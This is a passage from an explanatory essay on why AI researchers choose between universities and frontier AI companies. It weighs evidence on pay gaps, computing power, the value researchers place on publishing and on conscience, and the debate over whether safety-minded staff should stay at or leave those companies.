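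Researchers who are motivated by owning a stake might still stay if pay fell. The researcher in the example cares intensely about her stock, but she also expects every job outside the field to stop paying. If her grant shrank to $500,000, she might be furious and still stay, because no other employer would offer her a stake.

The belief that AI will create a permanent underclass may be wrong. Most economists and AI experts do not expect one, as Sun acknowledges, and City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* says one is not coming. Sun thinks insiders are probably sincere but overrate how easily AI can replace other workers, because software is often the only job they have had. Code is unusually easy to automate, since a computer can check whether it runs and millions of examples are public. If belief in an underclass faded, the same stock would attract fewer people. Public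 listings may also weaken the belief's effect on careers, because anyone with savings can now buy Anthropic shares, though a new graduate without savings still needs the job to get a meaningful stake.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Bengio addressed his letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and aimed it at people who stay because they think they can make AI safer from the inside. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He told CBS News in November that even the companies' safety staff are contributing to the danger in some ways.

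Bengio also rejects the arguments for racing. American companies say that China must not get there first, and each says that only it can be trusted with the result. Bengio thinks that no company or country is ready to build such systems safely and that regulation will not arrive in time. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, on colleagues who have accepted the race and keep their heads down, even though they see a decent chance of it spiralling out of control. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting researchers as well as criticising the race, but LawZero also means that people who leave would not have to give up research.

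Carlsmith had answered most of these points eleven months earlier. He thinks it extremely important to hold AI development back, but that a pause only buys time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make the systems safe. He believes frontier AI companies can do some things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of any they find. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He says his own work there could still be worth doing even if the company did more harm than good.

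He concedes to critics that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who care about safety, that he would be adding to it, and that colleagues might change his views. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly about AI without approval, except about his own work for the company, and says he would see losing the chance to write as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. In an interview quoted beneath the post, Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, says a pause would be worthwhile if it persuaded governments or rivals to act, and much less so if they laughed and carried on. He would want to stop in any case if a very powerful model showed clear signs of malice.

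Some researchers who fear AI stay at the companies building it, and others leave. Hubinger stayed, though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Benton, who also thinks humanity may not survive, left Anthropic in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. He says many former colleagues feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. He doubts that the companies can restrain themselves while nobody outside can see what they are doing, so he expects to do more good as an outside inspector.

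The case for staying at an AI company may be right, but it is convenient, since that job offers the best pay, the best computers and the most prestige. Someone who tests models for danger can claim to be reducing the risk, but an engineer who makes them more capable needs a further argument. A company's good reputation can also draw people into the race. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, Coxon joined Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, then concluded that even earnest safety work could not make this kind of development responsible without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

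Departures may give the people who remain more influence. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear that their own staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon did, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced models, said commercial incentives and less careful competitors were keeping companies in the race.

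## Did pay draw AI researchers out of universities?

Researchers' career choices help check what they say about their motives. Academics who work on AI can often do similar work at a company for much more money, and this pay gap has grown since about 2012. If pay matters a great deal to researchers, more of them should have left universities as the gap grew, and more did. But over the same years companies also pulled far ahead in computing power and data, so researchers who cared more about experiments than money would also have had reason to leave.

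### Twenty years of earnings records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links people who published scientific papers to US Census Bureau records of where they worked and what they earned, and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counts people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision or data science. Earlier studies mostly tracked people through their publications and lost track of many who left universities, because researchers publish much less once they join a company.

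In the study, "academia" includes PhD students and temporary lecturers on a university's payroll as well as professors. "Industry" is every employer outside higher education, including hospitals.

Pay rose fastest for the highest-paid researchers. In the table, one researcher in a hundred earns more than the 99th percentile, and one in ten earns more than the 90th.

| Yearly earnings of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
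|---|---|---|
| Industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, 90th percentile | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay gap between AI researchers in industry and academia grew fivefold at the 99th percentile, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75%. Most AI researchers faced a much smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

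The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Most of those who left were young. The yearly rate rose from 3.1% at the start of the records to 6.6% at the end among researchers under 40, and from 0.6% to 1.1% among older ones. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

The number of academic AI researchers in the records still roughly tripled, from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry grew from about 3,500 to 22,500.

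Akcigit and colleagues say in the paper that the rise in pay "coincided" with the rise in departures. But in a commentary that bb.lv published in Russian as *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), they say that the best researchers are leaving because the pay gap has grown fivefold. The paper's evidence does not establish that causal link. Dividing the rise in departures by the rise in pay would not give a labour supply elasticity either, because companies were also creating many more jobs.

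The records also have two limits that matter for frontier AI companies. They stop in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four years before Meta's huge offers. They include stock only once it counts as wages, so they omit options that staff have not yet used and any later gains on shares. Restricted stock units like Anthropic's would not have appeared before the company's listing. The true pay gap in 2021 was therefore wider than the table shows. This slightly weakens the case that pay drew researchers out of universities, because the same modest rise in departures went with an even larger rise in pay.

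### Comparing movers with movers

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, so everyone in the comparison had been willing to change jobs. Simply comparing people who left academia with people who stayed would be misleading, because leavers may be more ambitious, more restless or unhappier in their jobs, and such people might have raised their pay wherever they went.

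They used moves made between 2004 and 2018 and compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same years. They measured how each person's earnings changed from before the move to three years after it, then subtracted the change for people who moved between universities from the change for people who went to industry. The difference was 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a premium of 63% for moving to industry (e^0.49 is about 1.63). For scientists in all fields, it was 0.21, or 23%.

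The 63% measures faster growth in pay, not the gap between industry and academic pay. Before moving, the people who went to industry earned about 37% less on average than those who moved between universities. If an academic who changes university earns $100,000 before and after the move, and one who leaves for industry starts at $63,000, a 63% rise takes the leaver to about $103,000, almost the same as the other. This comparison is rough because the leavers were younger and the starting averages do not adjust for that.

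Many of the researchers who left were probably PhD students and postdocs, who had never had a professor's salary to give up. A new graduate chooses between a company and whatever academic post is available, so the raise over a student's pay is a poor measure of how much money was at stake.

The comparison also includes only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so it leaves out anyone who disliked it and went back to a university sooner.

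Three years after leaving for industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had moved between universities. Some of the industry pay premium may therefore compensate for secrecy, but that part is hard to separate from what companies pay to outbid other employers.

### Accepted and rejected authors

Whether researchers move to industry depends on whether they get an offer as well as whether they want one. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, as a source of variation in offers. ICLR publishes every paper submitted to it, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the editor's decision.

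Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, where 6 means it barely merits acceptance. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers between those scores, the decision depended heavily on the editor. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested its consistency by having a different editor judge some papers again, and the second editor rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. Two equally good researchers can therefore end up with different CVs partly by luck.

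Miserocchi and colleagues used an online professional network to look up the later jobs of about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors had better papers and stronger records on average, so the researchers gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups matched on referees' scores, age, sex, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs. They then counted moves to six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), leaving out anyone who already worked at one.

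An accepted paper raised the chance of working at one of the six by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The paper's summary gives the range as 2 to 6 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points in the third year. For people who already held other academic jobs, it was about 2 points.

Acceptance shows employers that a researcher is good, and it is unlikely to make the researcher care more about money or computing power. The extra moves therefore suggest that many young researchers outside the big firms would go if asked, and that some of those who stay have not had an offer. But the study has no pay data, and an offer from Google includes computing power, colleagues and prestige as well as pay. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the six firms, so someone who left a university for either would count as not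 having moved.

The effect of an accepted paper differed between men and women. Among male students and postdocs, it brought the 9.4-point rise in jobs at the big firms and no gain in tenure-track posts, the academic jobs that can become permanent. Among female students and postdocs, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 points one to two years later but had no lasting effect on jobs at the big firms.

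Miserocchi and colleagues could not see job offers, so they could not tell whether these women turned down the same company offers the men had. If they did, that would be strong evidence that many talented researchers willingly pass up money. But the paper suggests that universities may have been trying harder to hire women, which would have given them better academic options than the men. The estimates for women are also less precise and come from only 728 people, compared with 2,354 men.

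### Why most academics stayed

Only about 3% of academic AI researchers left for industry in any year, even when the pay gap was widest. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) reports that, over their whole careers, 89% of 60,701 AI researchers had worked only in academia and 8% had moved from academia to industry. The study tracks people through their papers, so it misses some who stopped publishing when they left.

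The low yearly rate of leaving academia is weaker evidence than it seems that most researchers care about something other than pay, partly because departures add up. If 3.4% leave every year, about 29% will have left after ten years, or about half at the rate for people under 40. Those totals ignore people who return, and they count students who graduate into company jobs as having left academia.

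Many of the people who stayed may also never have had a tempting offer. Jurowetzki and colleagues estimated in 2025 that researchers about five years into their careers, with some of the most cited work, were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations (reported by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier on Security, 2026). If companies compete mainly for a small group, the millions at the top of the table were never available to most academics, so their staying shows little about how they would have responded to such offers.

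Some academics can also earn industry money without resigning. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards. These figures exclude most consulting.

Some academics stay by choice. Anasse Bari, who runs an AI laboratory at New York University, told Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, that he has had many offers from industry but puts his university work first. Sternlicht also spoke to Luís Amaral of Northwestern University, who fears that the companies' strategies will do catastrophic harm to society. Academics like them would either need more pay than companies offer or refuse the job at any price, and nobody has counted how many there are.

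Others leave before finishing a PhD. The head of computer science at the University of Chicago told Sternlicht that a star student with no work experience had dropped out of a PhD for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. He thought salaries were the biggest factor. Company researchers with PhDs can earn up to five times a professor's average salary of $155,000.

### Pay and computing power rose together

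Companies' lead over universities in computing power grew over roughly the same years as their lead in pay. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine learning models by themselves in the early 2010s and under 10% by the 2020s, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports from a survey that a typical academic AI researcher in 2024 could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies train their largest models on many thousands of GPUs.

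A simple model shows why this is a problem. Let *m* be the share of academics who leave each year, *P* the pay gap and *C* the gap in computing power. If both gaps attract people, then

Δ*m* = *b*Δ*P* + *c*Δ*C*

where Δ means the change over the period, *b* is the pull of pay and *c* the pull of computing power. The Census records show that Δ*m* was 1.2 percentage points. Pay might account for 1 point and computing power for 0.2, or the other way round, and both would fit equally well. Separating them takes a time or place where one gap changed and the other did not.

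Akcigit and colleagues found that moves by researchers under 40 to large, long-established firms rose by 46% after 2017, while their moves to other employers stayed flat. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves with more data and computing power. Large firms had the most of both, so the timing suggests that researchers moved for the computing power. But large firms also tended to pay more. Some of the increase may also come from the study's definition of an established firm as one more than 20 years old, since Google, founded in 1998, passed that age around 2018.

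Pay alone doesn't easily explain why these researchers went to technology companies instead of into finance. According to Sternlicht, quantitative research at hedge funds was until recently one of the best-paid routes for new PhDs, with pay that could reach $1 million or more a year. Yet researchers under 30 who left universities most often joined information companies or professional and technical firms. This is only weak evidence that the work itself also influenced their choice, because hedge funds hire few people and may not want computer vision specialists.

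Geoffrey Hinton's sale of his company also shows both motives. He and two graduate students founded it in 2012, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other to buy it. According to the Korean journalist 이, in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, the three stopped the auction at $44 million, although they could have held out for more, and chose Google as the place to continue their research. The price they accepted was still enough to make them rich.

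Academics who describe the current wave of departures usually mention both money and research resources. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, cited the companies' computing power, their data and the chance of a lucrative stock market listing, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put more weight on resources. He told The Information that he expects most colleagues on sabbatical at AI companies to stay there, and that after using industry's resources it would be very hard to go back to working with students who have little equipment, as 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

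Computing power cannot be the whole attraction, because companies now recruit people who need very little of it. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, including philosophers and economists. Tiku reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. These people may want the money, or they may want to influence a technology they think will change the world.

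### What a clean test would need

A clean test of pay would change what a company offers while leaving the computing power, colleagues and work the same. Changes in share price could provide such a test. Suppose a listed company offers a researcher 10,000 shares and gives her three weeks to decide. If the share price rises by 20% in that time, her pay rises but the computing power she would have stays the same. Across hundreds of such offers, a company could check whether candidates accepted more often after a rise than after a fall, but only the companies have the records to do this. The test would also be imperfect, because a higher price may persuade candidates that the company has better prospects.

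A clean test of whether computing power draws researchers to industry would give academics more GPUs without raising their pay. Universities now often get computing power through industry. Senior academics take long leave or spend a day a week or more at a company, partly to use its computers, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for America's National Science Foundation. A public programme with more good applicants than GPUs could choose among the applicants by lottery, then compare how many winners and losers left for industry.

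The trial would have to be large because few academics leave in any one year. At the latest rate in the Census records, about 34 of 1,000 losers would leave in a year. Even if GPUs halved that rate among 1,000 winners, the difference of 17 people would be only a little more than twice the typical chance variation.

No study since 2021 appears to have run either test. The ICLR study has the best design, but it varies whether companies notice a researcher, not what they pay. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence on computing power alone. It reports a 2022 survey that asked American AI researchers what held back their work. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry.

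Respondents considered talent much more important than computing power. For their most significant project, 90% said that specialised knowledge or skill had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy more or better computing. Academics reported spending less on computing than industry researchers did, but using no fewer GPU-hours on their largest projects. Academics were also more likely to say that their computing needs had outgrown their access.

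These answers suggest that a shortage of computing power did not push the typical academic out in 2022. They are less informative about the people frontier AI companies recruit, since the heaviest users of computing power were also the most worried about getting enough. Just over 500 of the roughly 31,000 people on the survey's list answered, and they did so before ChatGPT set off the race to build much larger models. The survey also asked what limited people's research, not what would make them change jobs.

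Recent departures from Google suggest that access to computing power can lead researchers who are already well paid to change jobs. Several left because the company was rationing its chips in favour of priority projects and paying cloud customers, according to Hoodline's *Bay Area Brain Drain As Google AI Stars Bolt Over Chip Squeeze* (2026), which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Some said they had founded start-ups to secure computing power themselves. Founders also own large stakes in their companies, so they did not have to choose between computing power and the chance of getting rich.

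## What researchers say they want, and what they give up to get it

When an academic moves to a company, pay, computing power and colleagues all change at once, so the move alone doesn't show which mattered most. In a survey, researchers can be asked about each one separately. Economists have also studied people who had to choose between money and one other thing they valued, such as the freedom to publish or a clear conscience. Those choices give a rough estimate of how much money each thing was worth to them.

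### Students who rank pay first

In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked considerations from 1 (most important) to 7 (least important). Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the named items, at 5.01. About 65% of respondents had applied to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft.

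Abdalla and colleagues then looked for people who had applied to companies they objected to. Someone who strongly opposed military work but had applied to Amazon, for instance, saw examples of its military contracts and was asked whether these changed anything. Only 55% of people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply.

The others gave several reasons for going ahead. About a fifth of respondents said the prestige and salary outweighed their concern. A similar share wanted to find out more or said it depended on the exact role. Another fifth thought no large company could avoid the problem, or made some other moral argument. Only 12 to 17 final-year students and graduates had a conflict on each of the survey's five issues, so a fifth is two or three people per issue.

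Some students argued that the company would just hire somebody else, and many of the AI researchers Sun interviewed justify their work the same way. Other students played down the harm. Abdalla and colleagues put 18% of respondents in a category they call moral disengagement, in which people keep a good opinion of themselves by playing down the harm or shifting responsibility to others.

Students can rank pay first for very different reasons. Canadians tended to write about needing any job, and one would "take internships from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Americans wrote more about the rewards, and one said that applying depended on how much the company would pay for their morals. Frontier AI researchers with several offers don't need to take any job they can get. The American's answer is closer to the claim that high pay draws people into work they think is wrong, but only 29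 of the final-year students and graduates were in the United States.

A ranking also does not show how much pay someone would give up for what they rank lower. A student whose likely employers are all similar software companies might rank pay first because it is the main difference between them, yet refuse to work for a tobacco company at any salary.

### What AI researchers said in 2019

Trained AI researchers gave money a lower priority in two surveys from 2019, well before ChatGPT and today's pay packages. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) questioned 254 people who had earned AI doctorates at leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. Between 64% and 70% rated each of these as extremely important in a job: room to grow, colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and the freedom to pursue their own research. About half said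 the same of each of salary, location and social impact. Computing power and data came near the bottom.

Aiken and colleagues also asked people how they had chosen their first job after the doctorate, letting them name up to five considerations. Among American citizens, 41% named salary and benefits and 42% named social impact. Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% named salary and benefits and 44% named immigration concerns.

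Just over half of the respondents worked in academia even though they rated academic pay as unattractive, which partly supports their answers. But "growth" may include the prospect of earning more later, in which case the salary figures understate how much money matters to them.

The other survey dealt with refusing work on principle. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) questioned 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. They found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. They asked everyone who opposed work on such weapons what they would do if their own employer took it up. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign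 or threaten to.

Thirty-one per cent is a large share, and it suggests that many AI researchers objected to some work so strongly that money might not have changed their minds. However, the question did not mention pay, and it combined resigning and threatening to resign in one answer. It also concerned a weapon that most of them already disliked. Someone who would resign over a weapon might willingly build a general model that a few colleagues consider far more dangerous.

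### Why surveys get money wrong

Surveys can understate the pull of money because a researcher can say they would resign on principle without losing any unvested stock. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used computer vision for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The petition is evidence of principle, but signing it with thousands of colleagues was a much smaller sacrifice than leaving.

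The 2019 respondents were probably also thinking about the salaries they knew. Someone who chose an interesting $150,000 job over a dull $200,000 one could truthfully call salary secondary, but might answer differently if the dull job paid $5 million. The question format matters too. Aiken and colleagues let people rate any number of factors as important, and a majority rated each one at least somewhat important. Abdalla and colleagues made people rank the factors, which is harder to do without admitting that pay matters.

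Other pressures push the answers the opposite way. Students have little money and may care much less about the next $100,000 once they have some savings. Some may also hide their scruples to fit in, which would make the field look greedier than it is. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents were concerned or strongly concerned about the military using their work, but they guessed that only 17% of the field was. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, and almost nobody thought that most job-seekers felt that way. A student who helped with the research asked to remain anonymous for fear that the project would look too political to future employers.

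Asking people to choose between whole job packages works better than asking what they care about. This method, called conjoint analysis, infers the value of each feature from people's choices. According to Stanford GSB (2008), David Montgomery and Dick Wittink interviewed business students this way in early 1978, then predicted which jobs they would take that spring. They were right 68% of the time, compared with less than 30% for guessing. So people's stated trade-offs can predict their choices fairly well, at least a few months ahead and among familiar kinds of offers.

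None of the three technology surveys singled out staff at frontier AI companies. Abdalla and colleagues mostly reached undergraduates, through professors' emails and university forums. Aiken and colleagues got answers from 11% of the people they contacted, and Zhang and colleagues from 17%. The researchers who answered Zhang were more likely to be academics than those who did not, and they scored lower on the usual citation measure. These surveys were therefore most likely to miss the people whom companies now pay millions. Those people are also self-selected, since anyone who thought the work unacceptable would probably not have applied.

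### One scientist, several offers

Comparing salaries across jobs is a poor way to measure how much pay scientists give up for freedom, because the best scientists tend to get both the highest pay and the most freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdocs, and kept the 66 who had more than one research offer. They had 166 offers in total, with an average salary of a little over $60,000.

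Stern's method can be written as

ln *w* = *a* + *bS* + *e*

where *w* is the salary in an offer, *a* is the general pay level that a particular scientist can command, *S* is 1 if the employer allows publishing and 0 if it does not, and *e* covers everything else. If a scientist has one offer of each kind, subtracting one equation from the other removes *a*, because the person is the same. What remains is *b*, the effect of being allowed to publish, plus chance differences between the offers.

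When Stern compared offers made to the same person, *b* was about −0.27, so a job that allowed publishing paid roughly a quarter less. This difference did not appear when he ignored who had received each offer. A biologist offered $60,000 by a firm that barred publishing could expect about $46,000 from one that allowed it. The result held after he controlled for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects. Employers that offered strong incentives to publish also paid less than those that offered weak ones.

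The well-known 25% figure is less certain than it may seem, because more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing and the estimate depends on the dozen or so that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. But he found the same pattern in other features, such as how freely scientists could choose their projects. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 said their best-paid offer also gave them the most freedom.

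Akcigit and colleagues put the pay premium for academics who moved into industry at 0.49 on the same logarithmic scale. If AI researchers valued publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, and every company banned it, the ban would account for 0.27 of that premium, or a little over half. The true share is probably much smaller, because the academics who moved still published some papers.

It is much less clear how the discount applies to someone earning millions. A quarter of $2 million is $500,000 a year, which would be an enormous amount to give up in order to publish. But if the biologists were giving up a fixed sum of about $15,000, that sum would be trivial next to a frontier AI researcher's pay, even doubled for inflation. Stern's data cannot show whether the discount is a percentage or a fixed sum, because all the job offers in it had ordinary salaries. If the sum is roughly fixed,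 very high pay can outweigh most of researchers' other preferences.

### How widely the price varies

Stern's discount is a market average, which can hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade publishing against pay in a company job. Almost no amount of pay would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without any extra pay.

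Roach and Sauermann had earlier used a similar method on 1,400 young life scientists in *The Price of Silence* (2011). Each scientist gave the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their rules on publishing. The gap between a person's answers is that person's price of silence. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. People who valued it mainly as a way to get a better job asked for less money to give it up than people who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money could more easily replace a career benefit.

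Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who prefer industry care more about salary and access to resources, and less about academic science, than those who prefer a university career. A company that wants secrecy can therefore hire people who don't mind it, without paying them much extra. But scientists who rated their own ability highly, and those from top universities, wanted more money than others to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when the job allowed them to publish.

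This means that staff at frontier AI companies can keep their work secret without being especially greedy, because many of them may never have wanted to publish. The most sought-after researchers are more likely to mind the secrecy, and high pay may partly make up for it. No single figure can describe the pay researchers would accept, because the lowest pay that two colleagues on the same salary would take could differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

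### Extra pay for work that seems wrong

People accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish, and they should want higher pay for jobs that trouble their conscience. In *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank compared two jobs that differ only in their purpose, writing advertisements for a product that causes serious illness and writing them for a charity. The company would have to pay more than the charity, and the size of this extra pay, called a compensating differential, measures how much people care about the difference.

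Frank reported that, among a large sample of college graduates, even crude measures of moral satisfaction explained pay differences better than the usual measures of workers' skills and experience. Men and women gave up the same amount of pay for more morally satisfying jobs. Later studies mostly find a similar pay discount, but not the same pattern for men and women. Men earn less at socially responsible firms, while the results for women are less clear, according to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*. Swedish workers earn 10% to 20% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, according to *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, and the gap is larger for highly skilled people.

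People may accept such a discount for selfish reasons. Fortune (2016) described an experiment in which the researcher Burbano advertised identical work on job sites and told only some applicants about the employer's good deeds. Those applicants asked for 44% less pay. Burbano found that self-interested people responded as much as altruistic ones, largely because they expected a responsible company to treat its own staff better. An AI company with a reputation for caution may attract people for the same reason.

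Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, had students and a broader sample of Swiss residents rate how immoral they considered industries such as tobacco, weapons and lending, then compared the ratings with wages from a national survey. In the first set of industries they tried, an industry rated one standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary) more immoral paid 14.8% more. In a second set, it paid 7.4% or 9.1% more, depending on who did the rating. These figures are adjusted for age, experience and other characteristics, but the disliked industries may have had other drawbacks or profits that the data did not include.

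To rule that out, they set up a small labour market in a laboratory. Six people at a time competed for work over 15 rounds by stating the lowest pay they would accept, and a computer did the hiring. The job was to advise a stranger on which of ten options to pick. Nine options earned the stranger a Swiss franc and paid for one child's malaria treatment through UNICEF. The tenth earned the stranger nothing and cancelled a treatment. In some markets workers had to recommend a good option, and in others they had to recommend the bad one while claiming in writing that it would save the most children. The strangers took the advice 84% of the time.

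Pay for the dishonest job stayed higher than pay for the honest one. Beforehand, everyone had played a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, at the expense of another player and of UNICEF. Those who lied most readily got more of the dishonest work because they asked for the least extra money to do it. They had no advantage in getting the honest job.

The same mechanism could operate in AI, but everyone in the laboratory knew that the advice was harmful, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their work is. A frontier AI company will therefore attract people who sincerely think the risk is small or the benefits are huge, as well as people who do not care. Both groups would accept lower pay than an equally skilled person who thinks the work could kill everyone.

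Suppose 5,000 people have the skills a company needs. Of these, 1,500 see nothing wrong with the work, and the other 3,500 would want an extra $1 million a year to do it. If the company needs 1,000 researchers, it can fill every post without paying extra, even though most qualified people object. If it needs 2,000, it must recruit 500 objectors, and if it pays everyone the same, the 1,500 who never minded will also get the extra million, as economic rent. So low pay for dangerous work would not prove that researchers think it is safe, and high pay would not prove that the people receiving it are uneasy.

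### Refusing a job that somebody else will take

Schneider and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the argument many AI researchers give for staying. This time the number of jobs was fixed, so anyone who refused the dishonest work left it to somebody else. Those who took it could give up some of their own money to reduce the harm. A participant who cared only about the children should have tried to get the job and then done it as harmlessly as possible. The more scrupulous participants still tended to hold back, which suggests they wanted to avoid involvement, whatever the result.

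Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, and Bengio, who urges safety-minded staff to leave, disagree about much the same choice. If AI researchers resemble the laboratory participants, many of the most scrupulous will stay out of AI companies even when they could do some good there, so the companies will have fewer of them than the "someone will do it anyway" argument implies.

In the same experiment, people who took the dishonest job were more likely to pay to reduce its harm than people in a matching beneficial job were to pay to increase its benefits. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that the dishonest workers may have been more willing to spend money because they earned more, or that they wanted to make up for what they had done.

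These studies also allow a rough estimate of how much of a frontier researcher's pay could be compensation for a bad conscience. If people thought AI work was three standard deviations morally worse than the average job, the largest Swiss estimate, 14.8% per standard deviation, would imply pay about 50% higher than for similar work. OpenAI's average stock pay was about 34 times the average at other large technology companies before they went public. The Swiss figures come from ordinary workers, and a few very worried researchers might demand far more than 50%. But unease can explain only a small part of such pay, and competition for scarce people is a likelier cause of the rest. Salaries do not clearly reflect companies' reputations for caution either. In the San Francisco visa filings, Anthropic's median salary was only 3% below OpenAI's, and differences in their stock grants could easily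 outweigh that gap.

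## Offers accepted and refused in the bidding between companies

Competition's effect on pay is clearest when one company tries to hire another's researchers. Some of these offers run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and journalists have reported who accepted and who refused. These decisions show how much a researcher cares about money only if one knows what the person already had and what they would have given up by moving. Even so, commentators often treat a refusal as proof that researchers do not care about money, and an acceptance as proof that they care about little else.

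### OpenAI's first hires

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could not offer its own shares. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become its top researcher, said he had turned down offers of several times his OpenAI pay and that others had done the same (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*).

According to emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. On launch day, Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers for the whole team. He thought they were all there for the mission, but he proposed raising their pay anyway. OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary and asked everyone to promise to ignore other offers. The team also got some stock in Y Combinator, the start-up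 investor that Altman then ran. Even so, Zaremba seems to have given up more than half of what Facebook would have paid him.

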